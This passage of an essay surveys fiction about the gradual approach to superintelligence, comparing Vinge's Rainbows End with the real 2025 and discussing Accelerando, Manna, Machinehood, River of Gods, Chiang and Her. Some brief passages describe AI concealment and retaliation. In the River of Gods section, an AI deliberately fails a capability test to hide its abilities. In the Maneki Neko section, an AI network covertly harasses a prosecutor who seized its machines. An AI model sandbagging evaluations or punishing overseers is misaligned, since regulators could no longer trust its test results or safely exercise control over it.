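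Xu works with Mike Villas, a boy close to failing basic mathematics, on a swarm of tiny flying machines. She works out the power supply with almost no help from a computer. He makes the machines stable in less than an hour, using software he doesn't understand, and she says the simulations alone would have taken her days to set up. Expertise still has value in this world, but people who can't use the tools have trouble getting paid for theirs.

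The school's central subject is Search and Analysis. Pupils learn to put questions to "answer boards", where people with a shared interest solve problems together, usually for nothing. Pupils can find answers easily but have trouble understanding them. Their teacher, Ms. Chumlig, warns that "you've got to know something about something", and jokes that studying is a special way to prepare for searching. Everyone wants to become a coordinating agent, who brings other people's skills together, because that role offers the most fame and money, but she has to tell the class that few of them will.

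This is close to the shrinking productive elite of Vinge's 1993 essay, but described from the viewpoint of people who may not get into it. When Xu asks what happens to those who try their hardest and still aren't good enough, Chumlig, a teacher, answers that everybody has some special talent to build on. Vinge leaves open whether this is true.

Much of the work comes through "affiliances", chains of contracts in which each person hires the next. In an outdoor game, a giant lizard offers Mike money to befriend the old people at his school. The lizard says it doesn't know who is at the top of the chain. Mike checks that the payment is genuine, then reads the list of targets and realises that he may be helping to set up blackmail, but he takes the job anyway. Later he notices that the lizard's English matches Ms. Chumlig's.

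Almost everyone wears contact lenses that draw images over the world, controlled by computers in their clothes. Groups called "belief circles" maintain shared fantasies, so one walker may see only a canyon where another sees a castle above it. County workers can look through the soil at a drainage pipe. Users can't always choose what they see, though. Every morning, the school's administration covers its inside walls with official news.

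### The library, the state and Rabbit

At the University of California, San Diego, a company is digitising the library by shredding the books and photographing the fragments. The project has a reasonable purpose, which is to make the whole collection searchable. The company starts with science fiction because fewer people will complain. Several of Gu's elderly acquaintances join a plot to stop the project, without knowing that the plot is cover for something worse.

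Fear of cheap weapons is behind all this. In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (2006), Vinge asked the interviewer to imagine a 50-dollar device that could destroy a country, so that anyone in a bad mood would be a threat to national survival. Governments in the novel have come to see this prospect as a bigger enemy than each other. They have reduced some of the injustices that breed terrorism, and they watch nearly everything.

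In the novel, the law requires every processor to contain a Secure Hardware Environment, a layer that the US Department of Homeland Security can monitor or take over. The department could lock a fleeing bank robber inside a driverless car and send the car to the police. Citizens respond partly by lying, and a group called the Friends of Privacy spreads so much false information about people that searchers struggle to find what is true. Vinge said in 2005 that he made law enforcement pervasive in the novel so that the secret police could plausibly beat the hackers.

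Even this isn't enough for Alfred Vaz, an Indian intelligence officer. He secretly develops a form of mind control while helping his European and Japanese colleagues search for whoever is developing it. An early test infects people at a football match with a virus, then uses an advertisement to make them buy nougat. Vaz is the book's villain, but he is trying to prevent a catastrophe that Vinge thought Vaz was probably right to fear.

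Vaz's group hires a brilliant, childish hacker who appears as a rabbit. As the Mysterious Stranger, Rabbit also offers to restore Gu's ability to write poetry if Gu betrays his daughter-in-law. Some of the intelligence officers suspect that Rabbit is an artificial intelligence, but they can't prove it. James Pulizzi treats Rabbit as an AI in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Vinge told Farrell that the text has no definite answer.

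Vinge explained that Rabbit is an extreme case of something ordinary in *Rainbows End*, where characters rely on many unseen helpers. Vaz seems impossibly capable because he has a large staff, and about 25 marines guard the whole south-western United States with the support of thousands of analysts. When everyone acts through a network, people can't easily tell a superhuman mind from a person with a great deal of help. The singularity's first superhuman mind might already exist in the novel's society, and the people paid to look for it would be unsure.

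### Which institutions survive

Vinge kept most of the familiar institutions but changed how they work. Schools still have classrooms, grades, parents' meetings and a Department of Education, and pupils attend in person because it is harder to ignore a teacher in the same room. FedEx still delivers parcels, but they fall from the sky into the customer's hands. Families still argue, old people move into care homes, the county repairs its drains, and countries have armies and spies.

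Affiliances have partly replaced lasting employment. IBM pays for three gifted pupils to go to university in return for a share of their later earnings, even if they never work for IBM. Universities still exist, but the library is losing its books. Education continues into adulthood. Military and intelligence work depends on swarms of outside analysts, who can test a thousand theories at once but can also waste time arguing about procedure.

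In the book, institutions change least where people need to be physically present or to trust one another, which seems a sensible guess. The book also shows the intermediate period at its longest, with schools, armies and the law adapting for years before it is certain that any superhuman mind has arrived. Vinge said that the trends in the story would continue for some years and might eventually cause an abrupt change, but the book doesn't show one.

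### The trouble with writing about the near future

Vinge told SFmag that both "True Names" and *Rainbows End* were attempts at "serious discussion of the near future". The second was much harder because it had to cover biology, communications and politics as well as networks. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he compares science fiction to dreaming. Most dreams are nonsense, he says, but sometimes a person wakes up and realises they have underestimated a threat or a possibility.

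*Rainbows End* took about five years to write, and Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2008 that he had feared events would make it look silly before he finished. He was already working on it when he heard that Google planned to scan the world's books. He kept the book shredders in the novel because he liked the nightmare they would give librarians. To protect himself, he used a standard trick in which one character remarks that people have surely done this already and another explains why this project is different.

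Reviewers disagreed about *Rainbows End*. Colin Harvey, in Strange Horizons, thought Gu was Vinge's finest character but that the story felt set twenty years too early, because Vinge underestimated how much most people resist change. Publishers Weekly admired the technology but found little dramatic tension. The Alexandrian liked the thriller well enough but considered it a big step backward from "Fast Times at Fairmont High", which had shown augmented reality changing how people behave towards one another.

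Vinge hoped that surveillance would do limited harm, because governments need millions of happy, creative people to keep the economy going and so must give them at least the illusion of freedom. He thought the illusion might have to become very like real freedom to keep so many capable people satisfied. Pulizzi's political objection was that this relies on people being good in the aggregate. Vinge's hope also relies on governments continuing to need people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that need.

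### The novel and the actual 2025

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire reviewed the book's predictions for 2025 in *Revisiting Vernor Vinge's “predictions” for 2025* (2015). The memorial essay *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) and *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* later checked some of them against the real world.

| Vinge's 2025 | The actual 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast wireless networks nearly everywhere | Common in cities, mostly through phones | Came |
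| Hackers can track people through their devices | Phones constantly give away their owners' location | Came |
| Online fan groups are a force in public life | They are | Came |
| Strangers pay small sums for small jobs | Apps for driving, deliveries and online tasks | Came in another form |
| Silent messages sent with tiny gestures | Text messages typed on a visible phone | Came in another form |
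| A company shreds library books to scan them | An AI company cuts up books it has bought | Came in another form |
| Cars drive themselves almost anywhere | Driverless taxis in some cities | Came in part |
| Drones deliver parcels as a matter of course | Drone delivery in a few areas | Came in part |
| Nearly everyone wears lenses that overlay the world | Headsets and smart glasses that few people depend on | Did not come |
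| Only people who have fallen behind use laptops | Laptops are standard at work and school | Did not come |
| Newspapers have gone, even online | Many still publish | Did not come |
| Doctors can reverse some cases of Alzheimer's | No cure | Did not come |

Driverless cars show how quickly such a verdict can change. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* still listed them as being in the future in March 2024. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has graded his own predictions about them every year since 2018, included his experiences with the driverless taxi company Waymo in his review of 2025.

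The missing lenses matter most because nearly every scene depends on them. *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* suggests that the world may look more like the novel in the 2040s or 2050s, which fits Harvey's complaint that the book was twenty years early. Smartphones may also help explain why the lenses are missing. Vinge finished the novel before the first iPhone went on sale. Phones soon gave people maps, messages and search wherever they went, so they had much less reason to wear a computer on their eyes. *Pokémon Go*, the game that came closest to his belief circles, also ran on phones.

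Vinge's prediction about Alzheimer's was wrong for a different reason. Wireless networks improved a little every year, so he could extrapolate from the trend. But medical treatments, as Lemire pointed out, tend to be all or nothing, with doctors having nothing effective one day and something effective the next. Vinge had no trend from which to predict whether an effective treatment would arrive before 2025.

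The shredded library is the strangest success, because Vinge told Farrell that better scanning would almost certainly overtake this part of the story well before 2025. At first it did, as Google scanned library books without destroying them. Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written* describes how Google's partner libraries received digital copies and could open those that were out of copyright.

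AI companies later needed text, and Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying used books, slicing them up, scanning them and pulping the remains, according to the literary website Lit Hub's summary of a Washington Post investigation of the company's Project Panama. A contractor cut the books with a hydraulic machine, according to Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026).

Vinge joked to *Locus* that shredding solves a copyright problem, since "afterwards you still have only one copy". Judge William Alsup reasoned in much the same way in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit discussed in *Will a Landmark AI Settlement Make Authors Feel Whole?* (Cohen, 2025). He noted that each digital copy had replaced a printed one and that he had seen no evidence that Anthropic shared the new copies outside the company.

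The purposes were nearly opposite, however. Vinge's company destroys a library's collection so that everybody can search it, whereas Anthropic bought ordinary second-hand copies and kept the scans to itself to train its models. The blog Interconnected calls the novel "so prescient about AI training data". That is true of the cutting and scanning, but nobody in the story collects books to teach a machine to write.

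The largest thing the novel missed is software that can answer questions. When Vinge's pupils have a question, they take it to other people on the answer boards, and a boy who doesn't know what a ribosome is gets no help from a board on genetics. A real pupil in 2025 could ask a chatbot what a ribosome is and keep asking until the answer made sense. In the novel, search and analysis is supposed to be the heart of the economy, but software now does a good deal of both.

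Some of the social effects Vinge imagined arrived anyway. Two of Mike's friends hand in a project they ordered from Vancouver and could not have explained, and their teacher gives them an A without asking where they got it. Teachers now have the same problem with essays written by chatbots. Harvey noticed that technology in the novel lets anyone make a film while real creative skill withers, so Gu's ability to put words together has become almost unique. Generative AI has raised the same worry about writing.

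Vinge had imagined machines somewhat like chatbots, but placed them thousands of years in the future. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* finds them throughout his space novels, though one reader remembered those machines as acting more independently than today's language models. In *Rainbows End*, the only important character that might be an AI is Rabbit, which hides from the authorities and belongs to nobody. In the real 2025, companies advertised their AI to the public, and hundreds of millions of people used it every week.

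## Other fiction about the approach to superintelligence

Gradual change is hard to dramatize because it takes decades and seldom reaches a climax in one scene. Vinge worked around this by using characters who had missed part of the change, such as Robert Gu in *Rainbows End*. Other writers follow one thing, such as a family, a job, a law or a pet, and let readers notice how the world around it changes.

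### A family that lives through the singularity

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows several generations of one family from the early twenty-first century into an age that people no longer control. Stross calls the first part "Slow Takeoff". Its hero, Manfred Macx, gives away ideas for new businesses. In a passage that Bayesian Investor (2005) quotes, Manfred expects people to be "obsolete as economic units" within a couple of decades and wants to make everybody rich before then.

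Work, money and law change together in these early chapters. Traders buy and sell people's reputations, and when everybody's rises at once, Manfred wonders whether there is a bubble in honesty. He keeps so much of his memory on computers that at one point he can't remember where to find it. Young Europeans insist that older people who can't cope with implants aren't really conscious. Yet Manfred is going through a divorce, and a FedEx courier still brings his parcels. In the second chapter he sets off for Rome to free the companies and break the Italian government.

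The change then leads through a singularity. Companies and lawsuits become conscious, and machines rebuild much of the solar system as "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. The review *Stross, Charles -- Accelerando* notes that the storytelling keeps a fairly constant pace despite the title, and that the main characters are still human long after humanity has stopped mattering much. The early chapters are the better guide to the intermediate period because the people in them still make many of the important decisions.

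### Errands for a network

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling imagined a much gentler change in *Maneki Neko* (1998). Tsuyoshi Shimizu restores old videotapes in Tokyo. One afternoon his pocket computer tells him to buy a second coffee and give it to a miserable stranger on a bench, who turns out to love that kind. Other strangers send his pregnant wife pickles and baby clothes. AI on a worldwide network records who has done a favour for whom and arranges the next one.

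The network can also punish people. Louise Hashimoto, an American prosecutor, has seized some of its machines. Since then her toilets haven't flushed, her letters have gone missing and old women with walkers have got in her way whenever she was in a hurry. In a Tokyo hotel, Tsuyoshi's computer tells him to buy a bottle of aftershave, which he hands to a tourist. The tourist's computer tells him to pour it into an air vent, and the smell disables Hashimoto's bodyguard, who is allergic to it. Neither man knows why he is doing it. Hashimoto complains that she could never prove any of this in court, because each act is trivial and the harm comes from all of them together. She flees to a mountain retreat without computers, and the network continues to operate.

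Hashimoto also objects that nobody pays tax on the gifts. Statisticians would have trouble counting them too, just as they miss most of the benefit of free chatbots. If a large part of the economy worked this way, people could live better while measured output stayed flat and the state ran short of money. Sterling's story doesn't go that far, since Tsuyoshi still earns a living and pays for his coffee by card. Even so, *TANSTAAFL! (There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Lunch)*, an essay in Lightspeed, which reprinted the story, calls the gift economy the story's truly fantastic element.

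Forethought hopes that AI will help large groups reach agreements they understand, whereas Sterling's characters can act together without understanding what they are doing, and most of them are happy with that. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Sterling described the story as "a detailed speculation on how it might look and feel" rather than a moral sermon.

### Software as the boss

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software replaces managers first, although most people expect robots to start with the simplest jobs. The fast-food chain Burger-G installs a program connected to the tills and the time clock, so it can predict when the bins will fill up. The program directs each worker through a headset, one small step at a time. To clean a toilet, an employee puts out the warning cone, says "OK", blocks the door open, says "OK" and fetches the mop.

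Brain uses figures to explain why the software would spread. Burger-G cuts more than 3,000 managers and other better-paid staff and saves nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per job. Higher productivity and better staffing save another $150 million. Competitors then have to install similar software to keep up. The teenage narrator finds the work easier and rather likes being managed by software that never shouts, but his father tells him that he has become part of a robot.

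One version of the story dates the software's first installation to 17 May 2010 and has nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers using such software by about 2014. The version on Brain's website gives the day but no year. Brain expected the change far too soon, but he was right that software could direct workers. Live Science's *It Has Come to This* describes a real restaurant system called Hyperactive Bob, which used cameras and touch screens to direct kitchen staff, and calls it "frighteningly close" to Manna. Delivery and taxi apps now direct many drivers in much the same way.

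The later chapters are much less convincing. Robots replace the workers too, and by the fourth chapter, some fifty years on, the government houses the unemployed in windowless brown dormitories with five-by-ten-foot rooms. Elections continue, but only candidates supported by the rich can get on the ballot. Surveillance and robot police make riots impossible. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but Brain covers the political change in two paragraphs, whereas he describes mopping a floor step by step. He doesn't explain how voters lost each fight, or who buys the hamburgers once most people have no money.

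Two visitors then offer the narrator an escape to a community in Australia where everyone shares in what the robots produce. The technology is much the same in both places, so the difference comes from who owns it. Growth models in which one household owns all the machines can't represent this difference in ownership.

S. B. Divya's *Machinehood* (2021) is set in 2095, long after bots have taken most traditional jobs. People live from one short job to the next, under swarms of tiny cameras, and nearly everyone seems to have an online tip jar. In most growth models, machines improve rapidly while people's abilities improve slowly or not at all, but Divya's workers compete with machines by buying pills that make them quicker, stronger or better able to concentrate. The pills harm some workers' health. Welga, a bodyguard, finds that the ones she needs for work may be permanently damaging her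 nerves.

Wolfe (2021), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya*, calls the plot essentially "the first machine uprising of the gig economy". A group that demands equal rights for every kind of intelligence kills several of the investors behind the pills and gives the world a week to stop making the pills. According to the description on the book site Margins, thousands of people then destroy their own bots because they fear a strong AI is taking over. As in Jedlička's social singularity, people are reacting to a machine they expect, whether or not it exists.

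Reviewers disagreed about whether the world of *Machinehood* is a dystopia. Mond (2021), in *Ian Mond Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya*, found it refreshingly free of dystopia, because democracy still works in the United States and India and people are about as free as they are now. SF Encyclopedia's *Divya, S B* classes it as dystopian. Chicago Review of Books' *An Unexamined Dystopia in “Machinehood”* (2021) described it as arguably a dystopia, though one that readers might be too caught up in the action to notice. People living through such a change might disagree in the same way, since they would also have more urgent things to think about.

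### A law against clever machines

Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods* (2004) shows gradual change through a law and the people who enforce it. By 2047 India has split into about a dozen states. Under American pressure, much of the world has adopted the Hamilton Acts, which ban AI above roughly the level at which it can pass for human. Police known as Krishna Cops hunt down and delete illegal systems.

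The state of Bharat hasn't signed the acts, but it limits AI anyway because it doesn't want the Americans to invade. According to the review *Ian McDonald River of Gods*, it allows slightly more advanced systems than other countries do. It makes this exception for *Town & Country*, a hugely popular soap opera with AI actors. This is a believable way for an international rule to weaken, since a country could bend the limit for a popular television programme without anyone there wanting superintelligence.

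The test also has a flaw, because an AI clever enough to pass for human could fail it on purpose. The authorities learn of "Generation Three" systems only after they exist, and Strange Horizons describes these systems as more than twenty thousand times above the human baseline. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about concealment, and it applies to any real law that relies on testing what a model can do.

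Outside the laboratories and the police, most of life in the 2047 of McDonald's *River of Gods* would be familiar. Yee (2006) remarks that "surprisingly little has changed", with Hindu nationalists on the streets, slums beside gleaming new districts and Western backpackers passing through. Two of the states are close to war over water because the monsoon has failed. The prime minister's government falls after a conspiracy exposes one of her closest advisers. McDonald's politicians have too many other worries to spend their days on AI, which is more realistic than many of the exercises in which players make decisions only about AI.

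### Raising software

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang 2010) follows Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, over more than a decade. A company called Blue Gamma hires her to train "digients", software creatures that it sells as pets for a virtual world. The digients are popular at first, but customers lose interest and Blue Gamma closes. Ana and a few other owners keep theirs running, though the software becomes obsolete and they can't afford to move it to a newer system.

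Chiang's central assumption conflicts with the idea of an intelligence explosion. The Cultural Gutter's *A Gift* (2010) explains that useful intelligence in the story comes only from experience, which nobody can compress. People therefore have to raise digients much as they raise children. If AI worked like that, each generation would take years to mature, and a machine couldn't quickly improve itself.

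The assumption has two problems. A company that had spent ten years raising one capable digient could copy it in minutes, so only the first would take that long. Today's language models are also evidence against it, at least for many skills, because companies train them in months on text that other people wrote. Chiang may still be right about judgement and character, which are harder to measure than the skills that exams test.

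Chiang is more persuasive about what happens to the owners. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, suggests that "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" could just as well have been called "The Lifecycle of Software Products", since companies see the digients as goods to sell. One owner hopes to turn his into corporations, which would give them some legal standing. Gordon, in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, points out that the people are caught in the market too, emotionally as well as financially. The story ends without a singularity or a court ruling, and Ana has to decide how much of her own life to give up for creatures that the law treats as property.

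Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) deals with the same question in private life. Theodore, lonely after the end of his marriage, falls in love with Samantha, the AI that runs his computer. His friends accept this fairly easily, and some have similar attachments. Samantha eventually admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other AIs go through something like a singularity of their own and leave for an existence that people can't follow, while the city the humans live in looks just as it did before.

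*Her* now seems prescient about companionship, which LEAP's experts expect many more Americans to seek from AI by 2030. It is much less realistic about work. Theodore earns his living by writing personal letters for strangers, although the AI on his desk could write them in seconds. Jonze needed him to be good with other people's feelings and bad with his own, so he lets Theodore keep a job that language models would probably take over early.

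### A contest with a fixed ending

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* for plausible, hopeful fiction about 2045 that included dates. It offered prizes of up to $100,000, and 144 teams from 44 countries entered. The rules required that AGI, meaning AI at least as good as people at every task, had existed for at least five years by 2045. They also required an uneasy balance between the United States, the European Union and China, with no major war or global catastrophe along the way.

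Each team had to fill in a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045. The entries for one year might be a new treaty, an invention and a rise in life expectancy. Teams also wrote two short stories about a day in 2045, answered a set of questions and made a piece of art, video or music. A team that wanted every country to share the benefits of AI therefore had to give the year of the agreement and describe an ordinary person's day under it.

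Unlike Kokotajlo, the contestants knew the ending and had to find a route to it. This is a good way to discover what a safe outcome would need, but a poor way to estimate how likely it is. The Future of Life Institute itself said that worldbuilding is not prediction. One contestant said on the institute's podcast that his own story was "extremely contrived". He expected AGI to arrive more slowly than in his timeline, and thought that if it did come that fast, people would be very unlikely to handle it carefully enough to survive.

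The rules were also in tension with one another. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained that they had kept the rest of the world close to the present so that entrants could focus on AI. He admitted that this was hard to reconcile with a technology able to do most human work, and left the contestants to explain how AGI could exist for years without changing the world beyond recognition. One team that shared second place, mostly Cambridge researchers, put a single central AGI in charge of its world, which eventually moved beyond nation states. A power balance between three blocs is hard to sustain on that path, even if it lasts until 2045.

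### What stories can add to models

Fiction can show how changes in habits, status and institutions affect one another. In *Machinehood*, Nithya designs pills and is the only earner in her family. She relies on a pill called flow to concentrate, and she can't take it once she becomes pregnant. Her Catholic husband opposes abortion, so the pregnancy threatens both her income and her marriage. A growth model would include the pill as a rise in output per worker. It would leave out that the pill also makes pregnancy much more expensive, which could affect how many children people have and what they want the law to allow.

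Stories can also suggest questions that nobody has thought to ask. Few economists would have asked whether a company's closure might leave its customers responsible for a creature they love, or whether young people with implants might stop regarding their grandparents as conscious. Both possibilities are worth checking for, even if they are unlikely.

But a writer can't change everything at once, because readers would get lost. Each of these authors holds some part of the present still:

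| Work | What stays familiar | Where the change leads |
|---|---|---|
| *Accelerando* | Family quarrels, even in a rebuilt solar system | Through a singularity |
| "Maneki Neko" | Marriage, small businesses, police | Left open |
| *Manna* | Private ownership, then elections in name only | Stops short, with two possible societies |
| *Machinehood* | Democracy, religion, family law | Stops short, with the status of machines in dispute |
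| *River of Gods* | Nationalism, poverty, party politics | Superhuman AI exists, but people still govern |
| "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" | Start-ups, job hunting, property law | Stops short |
| *Her* | Office work, friendship, divorce | The machines leave and people stay behind |

The familiar parts of a story are weak evidence about what will last. Wolfe was unnerved that Arizona still requires a husband's consent for an abortion in the book's 2095. That might be a forecast that family law will change slowly, or it might just add tension to Nithya's story. Readers usually can't tell which from the book alone.

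A larger distortion is that fiction probably makes people look more powerful during the transition than they would be. Readers need characters they can care about, and those characters have to make choices that matter, so human decisions tend to remain important in fiction however capable the machines become. A novelist would struggle to find a hero in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where no individual decision matters much.

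Slow change is also hard to fit into a plot. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote *The Turing Option* (1992) with the novelist Harry Harrison. Minsky recalls that two of his chapters were not published because Harrison and their editor thought they would slow the story down. He objected at the time, but later decided the other two were right. Chiang did write about a decade of slow change, and Fantasy Literature's review, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang*, criticised him for clumsy transitions such as "Another year passes." The Cultural Gutter's reviewer did not mind that the ending lacked a shattering revelation, but noted that this was unusual for Chiang.

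A crisis is much easier to write than gradual change. *River of Gods* packs its events into about three weeks, and *Machinehood* turns on a one-week ultimatum. *Plan B for Strong AI*, by the historian Michael Bess (2020), uses a short story about an android to illustrate a hard takeoff, which offers a beginning, a central character and a disaster. Simply because sudden events make better stories, someone who learned about AI mainly from fiction would expect transformative AI to arrive in a single dramatic week.

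Many similar stories together aren't strong evidence either, because writers borrow from one another and respond to the worries of their own time. Wolfe traces *Machinehood*'s manifesto back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921. He argues that robots stood for the exploitation of workers in the 1920s and for their replacement in the 1950s. Hopeful futures are rarer. Yelizarova, who organised the worldbuilding contest with Aguirre, thinks they are harder to write because the author needs answers to the world's most difficult problems, while a dystopia needs only one thing to go wrong.

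A story is most useful when readers test one of its causal claims separately from the rest of the plot. Brain's claim that software can replace supervisors before it replaces the people they supervise could be true even without the dormitories in his story. Researchers could test it by comparing how many managers and how many ordinary staff restaurants employ before and after they install management software. Regulators could also look at the exemptions that companies request to test McDonald's claim that a country will loosen its AI rules to protect a popular industry.
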